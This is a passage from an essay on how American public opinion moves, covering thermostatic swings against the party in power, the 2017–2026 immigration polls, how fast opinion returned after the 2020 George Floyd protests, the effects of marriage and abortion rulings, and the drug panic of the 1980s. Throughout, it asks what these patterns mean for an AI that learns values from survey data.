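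A learner could average over the whole cycle, but this works only if the parties govern for equal lengths of time. In the example they do, and the average is 50%, which is a fair description of a public centred between the parties. If Democrats held office for twelve of the sixteen years, the average for the same public would be 41.7%. Even a learner with a very long memory would produce an estimate that partly reflected who had won elections.

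In *What moves (spending) mood?*, Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin (2025) tested whether people respond to how much the government spends or to which party holds power. They looked at education, the environment, health and welfare from 1976 to 2019, and found that both matter. An extra $100 billion of total social spending lowered net support by about two points, and having a Democratic president lowered it by about three more. Earlier research had found no separate effect of party, so people may have started relying on party only in recent decades.

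In the same study, the public's preferred level of social spending rose substantially as the economy grew, but actual spending rose too, so much of the change never appeared in the answers. A value learner that recorded only "too much" and "too little" could therefore miss a large, lasting shift in what people want, and could also mistake a change of government for such a shift.

### Which opinions follow the pattern

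Coggins and colleagues tested their account on 34 series, each of which combines survey questions on one topic into a yearly "percent liberal" score. They took the change from each year to the next, reversed its sign when the president was a Republican, and averaged the results. A negative average means that opinion tended to move away from the president's party.

| Kind of issue | Examples | Series | Moved away from president's party | Significantly so |
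|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regularly divides the parties | Taxation, health, defence, gun control | 21 | 20 | 11 |
| Divides them rarely or briefly | Social Security, crime, space | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Equal rights | Black people, women, gay people | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Opinion on equal rights instead became more liberal by about four to seven points a decade, whichever party was in power. *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* (Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues, 2021) generalizes these results into three types of issue. Opinion on "partisan" issues cycles, opinion on "nonpartisan" issues has no reason to follow the president's party, and opinion on "cultural shift" issues changes permanently.

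Twenty out of 21 is impressive, but the series overlap, so they are not 21 separate pieces of evidence. The macroeconomics series shares some topics with the taxation, inflation and unemployment series, and the privacy series includes abortion. The significance test was also lenient, because it counted only movement in the expected direction. With the usual two-sided test, eight results would be significant instead of eleven. The pattern looks real to me in the aggregate, but it is much less certain for any single issue.

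The swings are also mostly small. In 16 of the 21 series, opinion moved away from the president's party by between 0.4 and 0.8 points a year, or three to six points over eight years. Defence was the exception at 2.4 points a year. Liberal opinion on abortion stayed between 60% and 70% throughout, even though the issue is among the most fiercely disputed in American politics.

The researchers acknowledge that their classifications of the issues were partly subjective, though they say they did not base them on the test results. Their treatment of Social Security is debatable. They count it as nonpartisan because Republicans avoid openly proposing cuts, but they also call it a potential party issue. If a developer needs to know an issue's class before setting a forgetting rate, someone has to make this kind of judgment for every issue the system learns about.

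Question wording doesn't seem to fully explain the classes. Some questions, such as "should the government do more?", invite an answer relative to what the government already does, unlike "should women have an equal role?" Questions about aid to cities and space exploration are also relative, yet their answers don't follow the president's party. Some of the equal rights questions are relative too, and opinion on those still trended.

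Even beliefs about facts may move against the party in power. The Breakthrough Institute's *Beyond Thermostatic Response* reports that the share of Americans who told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun fell from 61% to 50% between 2008 and 2010, as Barack Obama took office. The essay treats this drop as thermostatic, but it also notes that concern about the climate had been falling for two years before the recession, under a Republican president. The change of party can't explain that earlier decline.

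Support for the death penalty doesn't fit any of the three classes well. Its long rise and long fall each spanned presidents of both parties, so it neither followed the party in power nor changed permanently. The researchers' claim that cultural shifts are permanent is also less secure now, because their data end around 2010, before acceptance of same-sex relations stopped rising.

### Immigration before and after 2017

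Atkinson and colleagues describe the boundary around partisan issues as "elastic", which would allow an issue to change class when the parties divide over it. Immigration is the best recent example. Gallup has asked since 1965 whether the country should increase immigration, decrease it or keep it at its present level. The table uses the full record in Gallup's *June Wave 1 Final Topline* (2026). It compares the last poll before each president took office with the last poll of that presidency, or with the latest poll for Donald Trump's second term.

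| President | Want less immigration, before | Want less immigration, end or latest | Change | Model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush (Republican) | 38% (2000) | 39% (2008) | +1 | Fall |
| Barack Obama (Democrat) | 39% (2008) | 38% (2016) | −1 | Rise |
| Donald Trump (Republican) | 38% (2016) | 28% (2020) | −10 | Fall |
| Joe Biden (Democrat) | 28% (2020) | 55% (2024) | +27 | Rise |
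| Donald Trump (Republican) | 55% (2024) | 29% (2026) | −26 | Fall |

Before 2017, changes of president made no lasting difference to the answers. Opinion moved during those presidencies, but not as the model predicts. Under Obama, for example, the share wanting less immigration fell from 50% in July 2009 to 38% in 2016, whereas the model predicts a rise. Since 2017, opinion has moved in the predicted direction every time.

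Sides, Tesler and Griffin (2024), in *Pushed and Pulled*, argue that opinion on immigration became thermostatic because the parties had moved further apart on it. They say the same about race, but the evidence for that is weaker. The share of Americans agreeing that Black people had recently "gotten less than they deserve" fell from 45% to 40% between 2020 and 2024, and most of their other measures of how people explain racial inequality moved less. The large liberal shift of the previous decade mostly survived Biden's presidency. An issue may therefore have both a lasting trend and a small political cycle, and a classification that puts each issue in only one category will describe it badly.

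Before the 2024 election, Michael Tesler also predicted in Good Morning America's *Why immigration is a better issue for Trump* that a second Trump term would probably push opinion on immigration in a liberal direction again. By June 2025 the share wanting less immigration had dropped from 55% to 30%. A correct forecast is better evidence than an explanation fitted to the data afterwards, but this is only one forecast.

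It's less clear what people were responding to. Gallup's *Surge in U.S. Concern About Immigration Has Abated* links the rise in concern to the surge in illegal border crossings under Biden, and the fall to their sharp decline under Trump. If that's right, people were reacting to events, as in Wlezien's original model, not just to the president's party. The two explanations are hard to separate because crossings and the presidency changed together. A rise in crossings under a Republican would help distinguish them.

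Republicans' opinions changed most in 2025. The share wanting less immigration fell by 40 points, from 88% to 48%, compared with 21 points among independents and 12 among Democrats. In the worked example, only people between the two parties change their answers, but nobody there can answer that policy is about right. Gallup's *Americans' Support for Immigration Down, Still Strong* suggests that once their party was pursuing aggressive enforcement, some Republicans may have felt that the government was dealing with the problem. They could then stop asking for less immigration without viewing it any more favourably.

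Other questions in the same polls allow a rough check. Between 2024 and 2025, support for deporting everyone in the country illegally fell by nine points, and support for giving them a path to citizenship rose by eight. Neither question involves a comparison with the present level of immigration, and answers to both moved much less than the 25 points on the main question. This suggests that much of the 25-point swing came from a change in the situation rather than in people's values. But the share calling immigration a good thing for the country also rose by 15 points, from 64% to 79%, before slipping to 73% in 2026, so the comparison was not the only thing that changed.

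An issue can be polarised without being thermostatic. The decline in support for same-sex marriage came mostly from Republicans, but it continued after a Republican returned to the White House in 2025. *Immigration as a thermostat?* describes a similar relationship between opinion and policy in Western Europe from 1980 to 2017, which is some evidence that the immigration pattern isn't limited to American parties.

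### Half a cycle looks like a trend

The speed of a change doesn't show whether it will reverse. Opinion on equal rights moved by 0.35 to 0.68 points a year, and opinion on most of the partisan issues moved by 0.4 to 0.8 points a year while one party held the presidency. Suppose two opinions each rise by half a point a year for eight years. A straight line fits both equally well, even if one is halfway through a cycle and the other is at the start of a fifty-year trend. Surveying more people would give a more precise slope but wouldn't show which rise will reverse.

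The same problem arose with immigration, where opinion changed much faster. The share of people wanting less immigration rose in every poll from 2020 to 2024: 28%, 31%, 38%, 41%, 55%. Nothing in those five numbers indicated that nearly the whole rise would disappear within a year. The longer record would not have helped much either, because until 2016 the president's party made little difference to opinion on immigration. Tesler could predict the reversal because he knew that the parties had moved apart, which the series didn't show.

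Only a change of government can distinguish the two cases, and a single reversal could be a coincidence. As a crude test, suppose opinion were equally likely to move either way under each new president. The chance of it following the thermostatic pattern through three changes of party, as opinion on immigration has since 2017, would then be one in eight. For five changes, the chance would be about 3%. If each party governs for eight years, the first and fifth changes are 32 years apart, and the issue could change class while a developer waited for that much evidence.

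The cycle also has no fixed length. The presidency changed party every eight years between 1993 and 2017, a full cycle of sixteen years, and has changed every four years since then, a full cycle of eight. A learner's forgetting factor determines how much of either cycle it follows, but not the cycle's length, which depends on voters.

A developer can reduce the problem by collecting different data. If the system records the policy in force when someone answered, it can try to recover the level they prefer by adding that policy to their relative preference (P* = R + P). This takes some estimation, because surveys measure R in percentage points, while policy is measured in dollars or numbers of people. A simpler option is to ask people what level they want instead of whether they want more or less. Their answers could still change with the government, as answers about deportation did, but they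 wouldn't have to change whenever policy does.

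## How long opinion stays changed after a single event

A single event can move opinion within days, while a change of government takes months or years. The best-measured example is the murder of George Floyd. On 25 May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer, Derek Chauvin, killed Floyd, an unarmed Black man, by kneeling on his neck for nine minutes. A video of the killing spread the next day, and by the end of June Americans had held thousands of demonstrations against racism and police violence. Two large projects were collecting answers every day at the time, so researchers can follow the change in opinion from its start.

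### A large shift in a few days

Reny and Newman, in *The Opinion Mobilizing Effect of Social Protest Against Police Violence*, used Nationscape, an online survey that questioned about 6,250 Americans a week. They fitted one line to the answers given before 28 May, the day after protests spread across the country, and another to the answers given from then on, with the most weight on the days closest to that date. They estimated the effect as the gap between the two lines at 28 May. Statisticians call this design regression discontinuity in time. Because nobody knew the date in advance, people questioned just before and just after it should differ only in what they had since seen and heard.

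Unfavourable views of the police rose by 0.28 points on a four-point scale, or 27% of a standard deviation. The amount of discrimination people thought Black Americans faced rose by 0.19 points on a five-point scale, or 16% of a standard deviation. On a yes-or-no question that divides the public evenly, the shift in views of the police would be about 13 percentage points, as much as support for same-sex marriage moved in almost eight years.

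Several checks suggest that the shift was real. The number of interviews did not jump after the killing, and the people questioned before and after it were similar in age, race and party. Opinions about evangelicals and Barack Obama hardly changed. Reny and Newman looked at 15 earlier police killings of unarmed Black people, none of which had led to nationwide protests, and found little or no change in opinion of the police. Opinion changed about as much in counties without protests as in counties with several, but people who didn't follow politics or the news showed no significant change. Most people were therefore probably reacting to media coverage of the protests.

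Strong Democrats' views of the police worsened by 0.41 points, compared with 0.17 for strong Republicans. Among people who greatly preferred White people to Black people, the estimated change was 0.01 points, though this is imprecise because the group was small.

### A half-life of about six weeks

The same survey continued until early 2021. Griffin, Quasem and colleagues (2021) used it in *Racing Apart* to measure net favourability towards the police, the percentage with a favourable view minus the percentage with an unfavourable one. Net favourability fell from +44 to +20 in one week, the largest weekly change for any group the survey asked about. By January it had recovered to +43. The University of Maryland (2021) reported that the share of negative tweets among those mentioning Black people fell by 32% after the killing, but that this change was also short-lived.

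To estimate a half-life, we need at least one reading taken while the shift was fading. Pew's series on support for the Black Lives Matter movement, which campaigns against racism and police violence, has one. Horowitz, Cox and Hurst (2025), in *Views of Race, Policing and Black Lives Matter*, give the figures:

| Date | Support the movement | Above the 2025 level |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 67% | 15 points |
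| September 2020 | 55% | 3 points |
| 2023 | 51% | −1 point |
| 2025 | 52% | 0 |

Suppose support consisted of a stable level of 52% plus a temporary part that shrank by the same proportion each month. If the temporary part was S₀ at the start and Sₜ after t months, then

half-life = t × ln(2) / ln(S₀/Sₜ).

With S₀ = 15, Sₜ = 3 and t = 3, the half-life of the temporary support was 3 × 0.693/1.609, or about 1.3 months (under six weeks).

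The estimate is rough because so little of the shift remained by September. The half-life would be 1.9 months if the true September figure was 57%, and 0.8 months if it was 53%. It also depends on the assumed stable level, and using the 51% from 2023 gives 1.5 months. Two readings are also too few to tell whether support fell by a constant proportion each month, since a steady loss of four points a month would fit them equally well.

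The calculation also doesn't show how much of the change was permanent, because it measures only how quickly support approached 52%. If support had been 47% in early May, before the killing, the event would have produced a lasting gain of five points and a temporary one of 15, but the half-life of the temporary part would be the same.

Griffin and colleagues think the change in opinion faded because attention did. Mentions of Floyd, racism and Black Lives Matter on cable news began to fall around 10 June, and by the end of the month only a handful of protests took place each day. If Griffin and colleagues are right, longer coverage would have meant a longer half-life, and the six weeks may reflect the news in 2020 more than how long people hold a moral judgment.

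### A stable average can hide a wider gap

Although the average returned to its old level, not everyone had gone back to their old views. The table compares the two weeks before the killing with the last Nationscape surveys, from 12 January to 3 February 2021. The party gaps are calculated from Griffin and colleagues' figures.

| Opinion | Everyone | Democrats | Republicans | Gap between parties |
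|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net favourability towards the police | +43 to +43 | +32 to +27 | +63 to +68 | 31 to 41 points |
| Black Americans face "a lot" or "a great deal" of discrimination | 55% to 51% | 74% to 73% | 37% to 30% | 37 to 43 points |
| Slavery and discrimination have held Black people back | About 47% both times | 62% to 67% | 34% to 26% | 28 to 41 points |

The national average view of the police was the same before and after, but the gap between Democrats and Republicans had grown by a third. The gap in their views on slavery and discrimination had grown by almost half. A learner that tracked only the average would correctly register that the country's overall view of the police had returned to its earlier level, but it would miss the growing gap between the parties.

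The speed of return also differed by party. Republicans' net favourability towards the police fell by about 20 points in the first week and had largely recovered by early August. Democrats' kept falling until mid-June, when it reached −12, and seven months later it was still five points below its old level of +32. The survey ended too soon to show whether it was still rising towards +32 or had settled at +27. If it was still rising, the formula gives a half-life of about 2.2 months (7 × 0.693/ln(44/5)). If it had settled, the missing five points were a lasting shift and have no half-life.

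A half-life doesn't describe the change among Republicans, because their opinions moved back past where they had started. Their views on slavery and discrimination barely changed in the first two weeks, and the eight-point fall came later. Leading Republicans at first joined Democrats in condemning the killing, but as the summer went on, conservative media focused on calls to "defund the police" and on violence at some protests. The later fall may therefore have been a reaction to the political argument about the protests.

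We should be careful with the smaller differences. As in Gallup's polls, some of the change within parties could come from people switching parties, although Reny and Newman found no meaningful effect of the protests on which party people supported. The last surveys also followed the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, in which rioters injured many police officers. This may have made Democrats feel warmer towards the police, which would make the effect of 2020 look more temporary than it was.

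Reny and Newman found that White Americans moved back towards their earlier views, while the changes among Black, Latino and Asian Americans looked more durable, at least until September. Griffin and colleagues found that views of the police had largely recovered in most racial and ethnic groups by January.

### Implicit bias fell and rose again

Primbs, Holland and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of the 2020 BLM Protests on Racial Bias*, analysed racial bias tests that up to 428,855 White Americans took on Project Implicit's website in 2020. The average D score, which measures bias, dropped at once, from 0.258 in the four weeks before the protests to 0.195 in the four weeks after, and then rose by about 0.0002 a day. The researchers had instead expected the long decline in bias to speed up after the protests.

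At that rate, half of the drop of 0.063 would disappear in about 157 days and all of it in about 315. By the end of December, bias would have been roughly two-thirds of the way back. But the size of the drop is uncertain, because visitors after the protests began were older (40 on average, up from 32) and more liberal. When Primbs and colleagues weighted the visitors before and after to match in age, gender and politics, the drop shrank to 0.034. Half of that would disappear in 85 days, and all of it by mid-November. Implicit bias would therefore have taken about three to five months to return halfway to its earlier level, compared with six weeks for support for Black Lives Matter.

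Both estimates could be too short. Implicit bias tends to be higher in winter, so some of the rise between June and December would probably have happened anyway. The level just before the protests may also have been unusually low. *Disentangling effects of the COVID-19 pandemic and Black Lives Matter protests* (2025) found less implicit anti-Black bias between 1 April and 20 May 2020 than in the same weeks of 2019, so a return to the May 2020 level would still have left bias lower than a year earlier.

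The political pattern differed from the one in the polls. Implicit bias dropped among conservatives, people in the middle and strong liberals, but not among slight or moderate liberals. Openly stated bias dropped only among moderate and strong conservatives, and after the weighting there was no clear drop overall. Conservatives who chose to take a test of racial bias that summer may not have been typical, which could explain part of the difference.

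Visitors also came to think that society viewed Black people less favourably. Primbs and colleagues had expected the protests to change attitudes by making support for Black people seem more widespread, but they found no evidence for this. The drop in bias was no larger in states with more protests.

### Laws on same-sex marriage

A change in the law also happens on a particular date, but it stays in force after the news coverage ends. McGill University's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in the U.S* (2019) describes a study by Eugene Ofosu, Eric Hehman and colleagues of 35 states and Washington, D.C., which legalised same-sex marriage at different times from 2004 onwards. Bias against gay people had mostly been falling before legalisation, and it fell about twice as fast afterwards. Sloat's *Same-Sex Marriage Legalization Actually Changed Americans' Level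 of Bias* reports that the team found this pattern in both implicit and openly stated bias, using 949,664 responses to Project Implicit from 2005 to 2016 and 10,870 from a national election survey.

After legalisation, the existing trend in opinion became steeper, whereas in 2020 opinion jumped after Floyd's murder and then drifted back. A steeper trend has no half-life because there is no single jump to fade.

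In the other 15 states, same-sex marriage became legal only when the Supreme Court imposed it nationwide in *Obergefell v. Hodges* in June 2015. Bias there had been falling but rose after the ruling. Hehman told Sloat that he suspected the backlash had since levelled out or reversed, but the data end in 2016, so they can't confirm this. The ruling may also have provoked a reaction abroad. Turnbull-Dugarte (2020), in *Homonegative attitudes after Obergefell v. Hodges*, found that Israelis became more hostile to homosexuality after news of the ruling.

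The comparison between states doesn't prove that the laws reduced bias. States where attitudes were improving fastest were probably also the most likely to legalise, and Hehman accepts that laws and attitudes may each have influenced the other. Because states legalised on different dates, a single national event could not easily explain a change that followed legalisation in each one. But if the laws had doubled the pace of acceptance in 35 states between 2004 and 2015, we would expect national support for same-sex marriage to have risen faster too. In Gallup's polls it rose at a nearly steady pace from 1996 to 2022. Although bias against gay people is not the same as opposition to same-sex marriage, and the rise might have slowed without the laws, the national polls show no sign of a doubling.

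### The ruling changed what people thought others believed

Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Paluck measured opinion much closer to the Supreme Court's decision. In *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (2017), they distinguished personal attitudes from perceived norms, which are what people think others believe or accept.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms* describes research that began with an experiment before the ruling. Some participants read an invented expert opinion that the Court was very likely to favour same-sex marriage, and others read that this was very unlikely. Those led to expect a favourable ruling became more supportive themselves and thought that other Americans were more supportive too.

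The US Supreme Court's actual ruling on same-sex marriage had a narrower effect. Tankard and Paluck questioned 1,063 people five times between March and late July 2015, ending four weeks after the ruling. Perceived public support for same-sex marriage rose sharply, but people's own attitudes did not reliably change. Separate data, in which different people answered before and after the ruling, showed the same pattern. Tankard suggested that other beliefs, such as religious ones, keep personal opinions from changing.

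This need not contradict Ofosu and colleagues, because the two studies covered very different periods. If the ruling had doubled the rise in support from 1.7 to 3.4 points a year, the extra gain after four weeks would have been about 0.13 points, which is too small for a survey of a thousand people to detect. The panel is good evidence against a sudden jump in personal attitudes like the one in 2020, but it can't rule out a slow effect over years.

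If a value learner uses people's reports of what they think is right, a ruling like this one should change little in its data at first. If it instead uses what people are willing to say in public, or their guesses about what others would accept, a change in norms could look like a sudden change in values.

### Do changes last when institutions change too?

One explanation is that opinion stays changed when laws and customs change with it. Maximilian Primbs told PsyPost that even large protests are not enough on their own, and that long-term change in racial bias requires long-term change in "laws, customs, and cultural habits". This would explain why implicit racial bias rose again after the summer of 2020, while bias against gay people kept falling in states that had legalised same-sex marriage. It would also fit the laboratory experiments on implicit bias.

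*Perceived psychosocial impacts of legalized same-sex marriage*, a review of earlier research, describes a theory in which legalization can win people over, provoke a backlash, divide them or make little difference. It concludes that the evidence generally points to greater public support for gay people's rights.

But legislators and judges often change the law when opinion is already moving, so lasting changes in opinion would tend to accompany new laws even if the laws had no effect on opinion. A better test is a legal change made without local support or against the majority view. The 15 states where bias rose after *Obergefell* are one such case. Another is *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the 2022 ruling in which the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, against the view of most Americans.

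In *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, Clark, Paluck and colleagues surveyed Americans before a draft of the *Dobbs* ruling leaked in May 2022, after the leak, and after the official decision in June. They questioned some people repeatedly and others only once. Between the leak and the decision, views on whether abortion is morally wrong did not change significantly. Support for legal access did not change significantly among those questioned repeatedly, but rose by 2.6 points among those questioned once. People's estimates of how many Americans supported legal abortion also rose, by 2.0 to 2.4 points, which Clark and colleagues attribute to the extensive coverage of opposition to the ruling.

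The study measured personal opinions on abortion only after the leak, so it could have missed an earlier reaction. However, Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?* describes a separate panel of 3,000 people whose personal opinions did not change after the leak either. The Court did influence some narrower beliefs. After the leak, more people, mainly Republicans, said the Court should overturn *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that established the right to abortion. After the ruling, which concerned a ban from 15 weeks of pregnancy, people's average estimate of when a fetus can survive outside the womb fell from above 15 weeks to below 15 weeks.

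The Supreme Court's 1967 ruling against the remaining state bans on interracial marriage did not visibly speed up the rise in approval of such marriages, though it may have helped to keep it going. Few Americans approved at the time, and nearly all eventually did. That change looks like support for the hypothesis, and Sloat reports that Hehman and colleagues cite the rise after legalisation as a precedent. But in Gallup's polls approval rose by 1.6 points a year from 1958 to 1968 and by 1.5 points a year from 1968 to 1997.

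A law also doesn't guarantee that a change in opinion will last. Same-sex marriage has been legal throughout the United States since 2015, yet Republicans' support for it has fallen sharply since 2022.

Opinion can also change for years without a matching change in the law. Griffin and colleagues used a panel to follow people who were Democrats in both 2011 and 2020. The share of them who agreed that Black people had "gotten less than they deserve" rose from 38% to 73%. Because the same people answered both times, the rise can't be the result of people joining or leaving the party. It began well before Floyd's murder. Griffin and colleagues attribute part of it to Donald Trump, because White Americans who disliked him in 2016 changed their views most over the next four years. Repeated protests may also have contributed. *Implicit and Explicit Racial Attitudes Changed During Black Lives Matter*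 compared 1.37 million people's scores from 2009 to 2016 and found that implicit attitudes became steadily less pro-White during the movement's earlier years, but implicit bias on other topics was also falling then.

This fits Primbs's version of the hypothesis, because a new political climate is also a change in the cultural environment. But a definition this broad makes the hypothesis hard to test, because whenever a change in opinion lasts, researchers will be able to find some custom or habit that changed with it. The narrower claim, that laws make changes in opinion last, is easier to check, and the evidence for it is mixed. The best tests also tracked opinion only briefly, for about a year and a half after *Obergefell* in the 15 states and for less than two months after the *Dobbs* leak. If a law works mainly by changing what the next generation grows up with, its effect would take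 decades to appear.

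## Moral panics and fads: fast rise, fast decline and what remains

Laws may help a change in opinion last, but they can also outlast the alarm that produced them. In September 1989, 64% of Americans told pollsters that drugs were the country's most important problem. Eleven months later only 10% did, but the strict drug laws of the period stayed in force. In *The American Drug Panic of the 1980s*, the sociologists Goode and Ben-Yehuda (1994) call the episode a moral panic, with some reservations.

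### What counts as a panic

Stanley Cohen developed the idea of moral panic in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of how Britain reacted when two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers, fought at seaside resorts in the early 1960s. *Moral Panic Analysis* (Critcher, 2008) summarises his account. Newspapers exaggerated the fights, predicted worse to come and turned the groups' names into symbols of threat. Campaigners demanded action, the police and courts began looking for signs of trouble, and politicians called for tougher measures. The problem then disappeared from view or got worse. Cohen thought that some panics leave only memories, while others change the law or even how a society sees itself.

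The public's part in a moral panic is the hardest to observe. Cohen found in interviews that people could accept the newspapers' basic picture and still be sceptical about it. A value learner that learned from news articles could therefore mistake the newspapers' alarm for the public's.

Goode and Ben-Yehuda later proposed five criteria, which Critcher lists:

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
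| Concern | People worry more than before about what some group is doing |
| Hostility | They treat the group as an enemy of respectable society |
| Consensus | Society, or a sizeable part of it, agrees that the threat is real and the group's fault |
| Disproportion | The concern exceeds what the actual harm would justify |
| Volatility | The alarm appears suddenly and subsides quickly |

Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, thinks the list omits an essential element, the belief that the behaviour is a symptom of wider moral decline. After a series of teenage shootings in London in 2007, for example, one Conservative politician said that Britain needed to be "recivilized" and cited binge drinking, burglary and children's allergies as further evidence. Police figures at the time showed murders and gun crime falling.

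### Who decides that an alarm is excessive?

Anyone who calls an alarm disproportionate needs a measure of the danger and a view of how much alarm it deserves.

Simon Watney, who wrote about the reaction to AIDS, objected that sociologists who call a reaction disproportionate are comparing it with their own picture of reality rather than with reality itself, and that whose picture prevails depends on power. Garland partly agrees. He thinks researchers can establish, at least approximately, how many robberies took place, how much damage they did and how large a risk is. But people who agree on all of that may still disagree about how wrong the behaviour is, and sociology has no special authority to settle the matter.

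Both kinds of disagreement arose over "mugging" in Britain. Stuart Hall and colleagues argued in 1978 that the country had panicked about street robbery without any statistical increase in it. The criminologist P. J. Waddington disputed both their reading of the crime figures and their judgment of how people ought to respond to violent crime.

Garland points out that researchers seldom call an alarm a moral panic if they share it. Philip Jenkins, who had written several books on moral panics, set out to show that concern about child pornography on the internet was another one. He found far more of this material than he had expected, and much of it was worse, so he tried to raise public concern instead. This is some evidence that facts can overturn a researcher's verdict. It also suggests that researchers may be less likely to check whether an alarm is justified when it offends their own values.

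Cohen later allowed for "good" moral panics. According to David, Rohloff and colleagues in *The Idea of Moral Panic*, he came to think that people panic too little about torture and genocide, and that campaigns about such things can be legitimate. Critcher would regard a good moral panic as a contradiction in terms. If Cohen is right, a panic need not be disproportionate, so knowing that something is a panic doesn't help a developer decide whether a system should ignore it. On Critcher's view, a developer who wanted a system to ignore panics would first have to decide which alarms were excessive, which is partly a moral judgment of the kind the system was supposed to learn from people.

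### The American drug panic

Goode and Ben-Yehuda collected the poll results below. All but the last come from The New York Times and CBS News.

| Date | Drugs are the country's most important problem |
|---|---|
| April 1986 | 2% |
| August 1986 | 13% |
| September 1989 | 64% |
| November 1989 | 38% |
| April 1990 | 30% |
| July 1990 | 18% |
| August 1990 | 10% |
| Early 1990s (Gallup) | 8% to 12% |

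In 1986, crack was spreading in some city neighbourhoods, including some near the offices of national news organisations. Few Americans had heard of this smokable form of cocaine a year earlier. Two well-known young athletes died from cocaine within eight days in June. Congressional elections were due in November, and politicians who noticed the public's concern added to it. The 64% in 1989 followed a run of television programmes about drugs and a speech in which President George H. W. Bush declared a "war on drugs".

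Concern about drugs fell to its later level of about 10% within eleven months of the peak. The half-life formula used for the 2020 protests gives different answers depending on which later poll is used. If 10% is the stable level, the temporary part shrank from 54 points to 28 by November, which implies a half-life of about two months. The April poll implies almost five months, and the July poll about three and a half. The decline was fast, then slow, then fast again, so no single half-life describes it well.

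The rise is harder to describe because the series has a three-year gap. Goode and Ben-Yehuda say that concern kept growing for most of that time. But their count of magazine articles on drug topics peaked twice, going from 103 in 1985 to 280 in 1986, down to 116 in 1987, up to 222 in 1989 and down to 128 in 1990. Public concern may also have peaked twice. If so, the polls were too far apart to show the dip.

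Goode and Ben-Yehuda explain the decline by arguing that issues compete for attention, and that the recession and the Persian Gulf crisis displaced drugs. The question encourages this because it asks for the single most important problem, so someone could answer "drugs" in 1989 and "the economy" in 1990 without thinking any better of drugs. However, concern about drugs had already lost 46 of the 54 points by July 1990, and Iraq did not invade Kuwait until August, so the Gulf crisis can explain only the end of the decline. The loss of media interest, which they also mention, fits the dates better.

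Goode and Ben-Yehuda give a "qualified yes" when asking whether the alarm over drugs in the 1980s was disproportionate. Fewer Americans were using illegal drugs then than in the late 1970s. Yet in 1979, when one in ten high school seniors used marijuana every day, drugs did not appear among the main problems in any of three Gallup polls. The yes is qualified because heavy cocaine use was increasing, and the hospitals in one government study recorded six times as many fatal cocaine overdoses in 1985 as in 1979. But campaigners hardly ever cited the overdose figures. They relied on claims that went beyond the evidence, such as an advertisement's comparison of snorting cocaine to firing a revolver up one's nose.

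### Attention, attitudes and laws

The polls on the most important problem measure attention, and attention had the shortest life of anything that changed in those years.

Moral attitudes to drugs moved much more slowly. Goode and Ben-Yehuda date the decline in tolerance to about 1980, five or six years before the panic. The rise and fall of attention in 1986–1990 would be hard to find in the GSS record on legalising marijuana, where support fell during the 1980s and then rose for three decades. Support for legalisation is an imperfect measure, because the panic was mainly about crack, and people can want a drug to be legal while disapproving of those who use it. But it is closer to a moral attitude than naming a national problem is.

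The laws also outlasted the public's attention. In September 1986 the House of Representatives passed a package of drug measures by 393 votes to 16. The Senate approved the final version, which cost $1.7 billion, in October, and President Ronald Reagan signed it. Under this law, five grams of crack carried the same five-year minimum sentence as 500 grams of powder cocaine. Congress kept that ratio until 2010, twenty years after public concern had subsided, and then reduced it without eliminating it. Eleven states had decriminalised the possession of small amounts of marijuana in the 1970s. No state did so in the 1980s, and voters in Oregon and Alaska made it a crime again.

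Government activity that depended on continued political interest faded sooner than laws, which stay in force until legislators repeal them. An office needs money every year. The White House drug office went from 146 staff under George H. W. Bush to 24 under Bill Clinton in 1993, and most of the anti-drug organisations founded in the 1980s had closed by the time Goode and Ben-Yehuda were writing.

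Garland says the drug panic drove the growth of mass imprisonment in the United States, but also warns against attributing too much to panics and too little to reasonable responses to real problems. Panics and reasonable responses are often hard to separate. Some of the drug laws might have passed without a panic, since tolerance was already falling and heavy cocaine use was rising.

Mistaken beliefs can also outlive the alarm. Early studies reported that babies whose mothers had used cocaine suffered serious harm, and the government's drug policy director claimed that 375,000 such babies were born each year, a tenth of all births. In a newspaper's survey of 15 states, more than 70% of people favoured criminal penalties for women whose drug use in pregnancy harmed their babies. But the early studies had not allowed for drinking, smoking, poor diet or lack of medical care. By the early 1990s,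 studies that allowed for these factors attributed most of the harm to them. Goode and Ben-Yehuda note that the corrections received very little coverage, and they expected much of the public to keep believing the original story. A value learner that recorded only the 70% could not infer how many people would still favour punishment if they knew about the later research.

### From a year to two centuries

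Other episodes that researchers call panics had very different lengths.

| Episode | Approximate duration | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Mugging, Britain | 13 months, 1972–1973 | Support for a wider law-and-order campaign |
| Missing children, United States | About four years, from 1981 | Two federal laws and a national centre |
| Drugs, United States | About four years, 1986–1990 | Long minimum sentences |
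| Ritual abuse, United States | At least eleven years, from 1983 | Convictions |
| Witch-hunts, Europe | Much of the 16th and 17th centuries | Mass executions |

The campaign over missing children began after a man abducted and murdered a boy in Florida. Activists claimed that 1.5 million children disappeared each year, and Critcher reports that attention declined from 1985, when journalists began to attack the numbers. The alarm over ritual abuse lasted much longer. In 1983, parents accused staff at the McMartin preschool in California of abusing children, and similar allegations, many involving satanic rituals, followed at other day care centres. Goode and Ben-Yehuda still called the scare "current" in 1994. Britain had a similar scare in the early 1990s. Garland describes that panic as apparently "entirely delusional" and wrote in 2008 that people were still in prison because of it.

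The difference may have arisen because allegations kept appearing in new places and each prosecution kept the subject in the news. The McMartin case alone took seven years. Each local alarm may have been fairly short even though the series was long. The drug panic can also be divided in different ways, as one episode of four years, two shorter ones, or part of a cycle that ran through the twentieth century. Any average length therefore depends on where researchers draw these boundaries.

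The evidence these accounts cite includes no survey that measured public opinion about ritual abuse often enough to give a half-life comparable to the one for drugs. Goode and Ben-Yehuda thought only a minority of the public took the scare seriously, so a panic can evidently lead to prison sentences without changing average opinion much.

### Panics are short partly by definition

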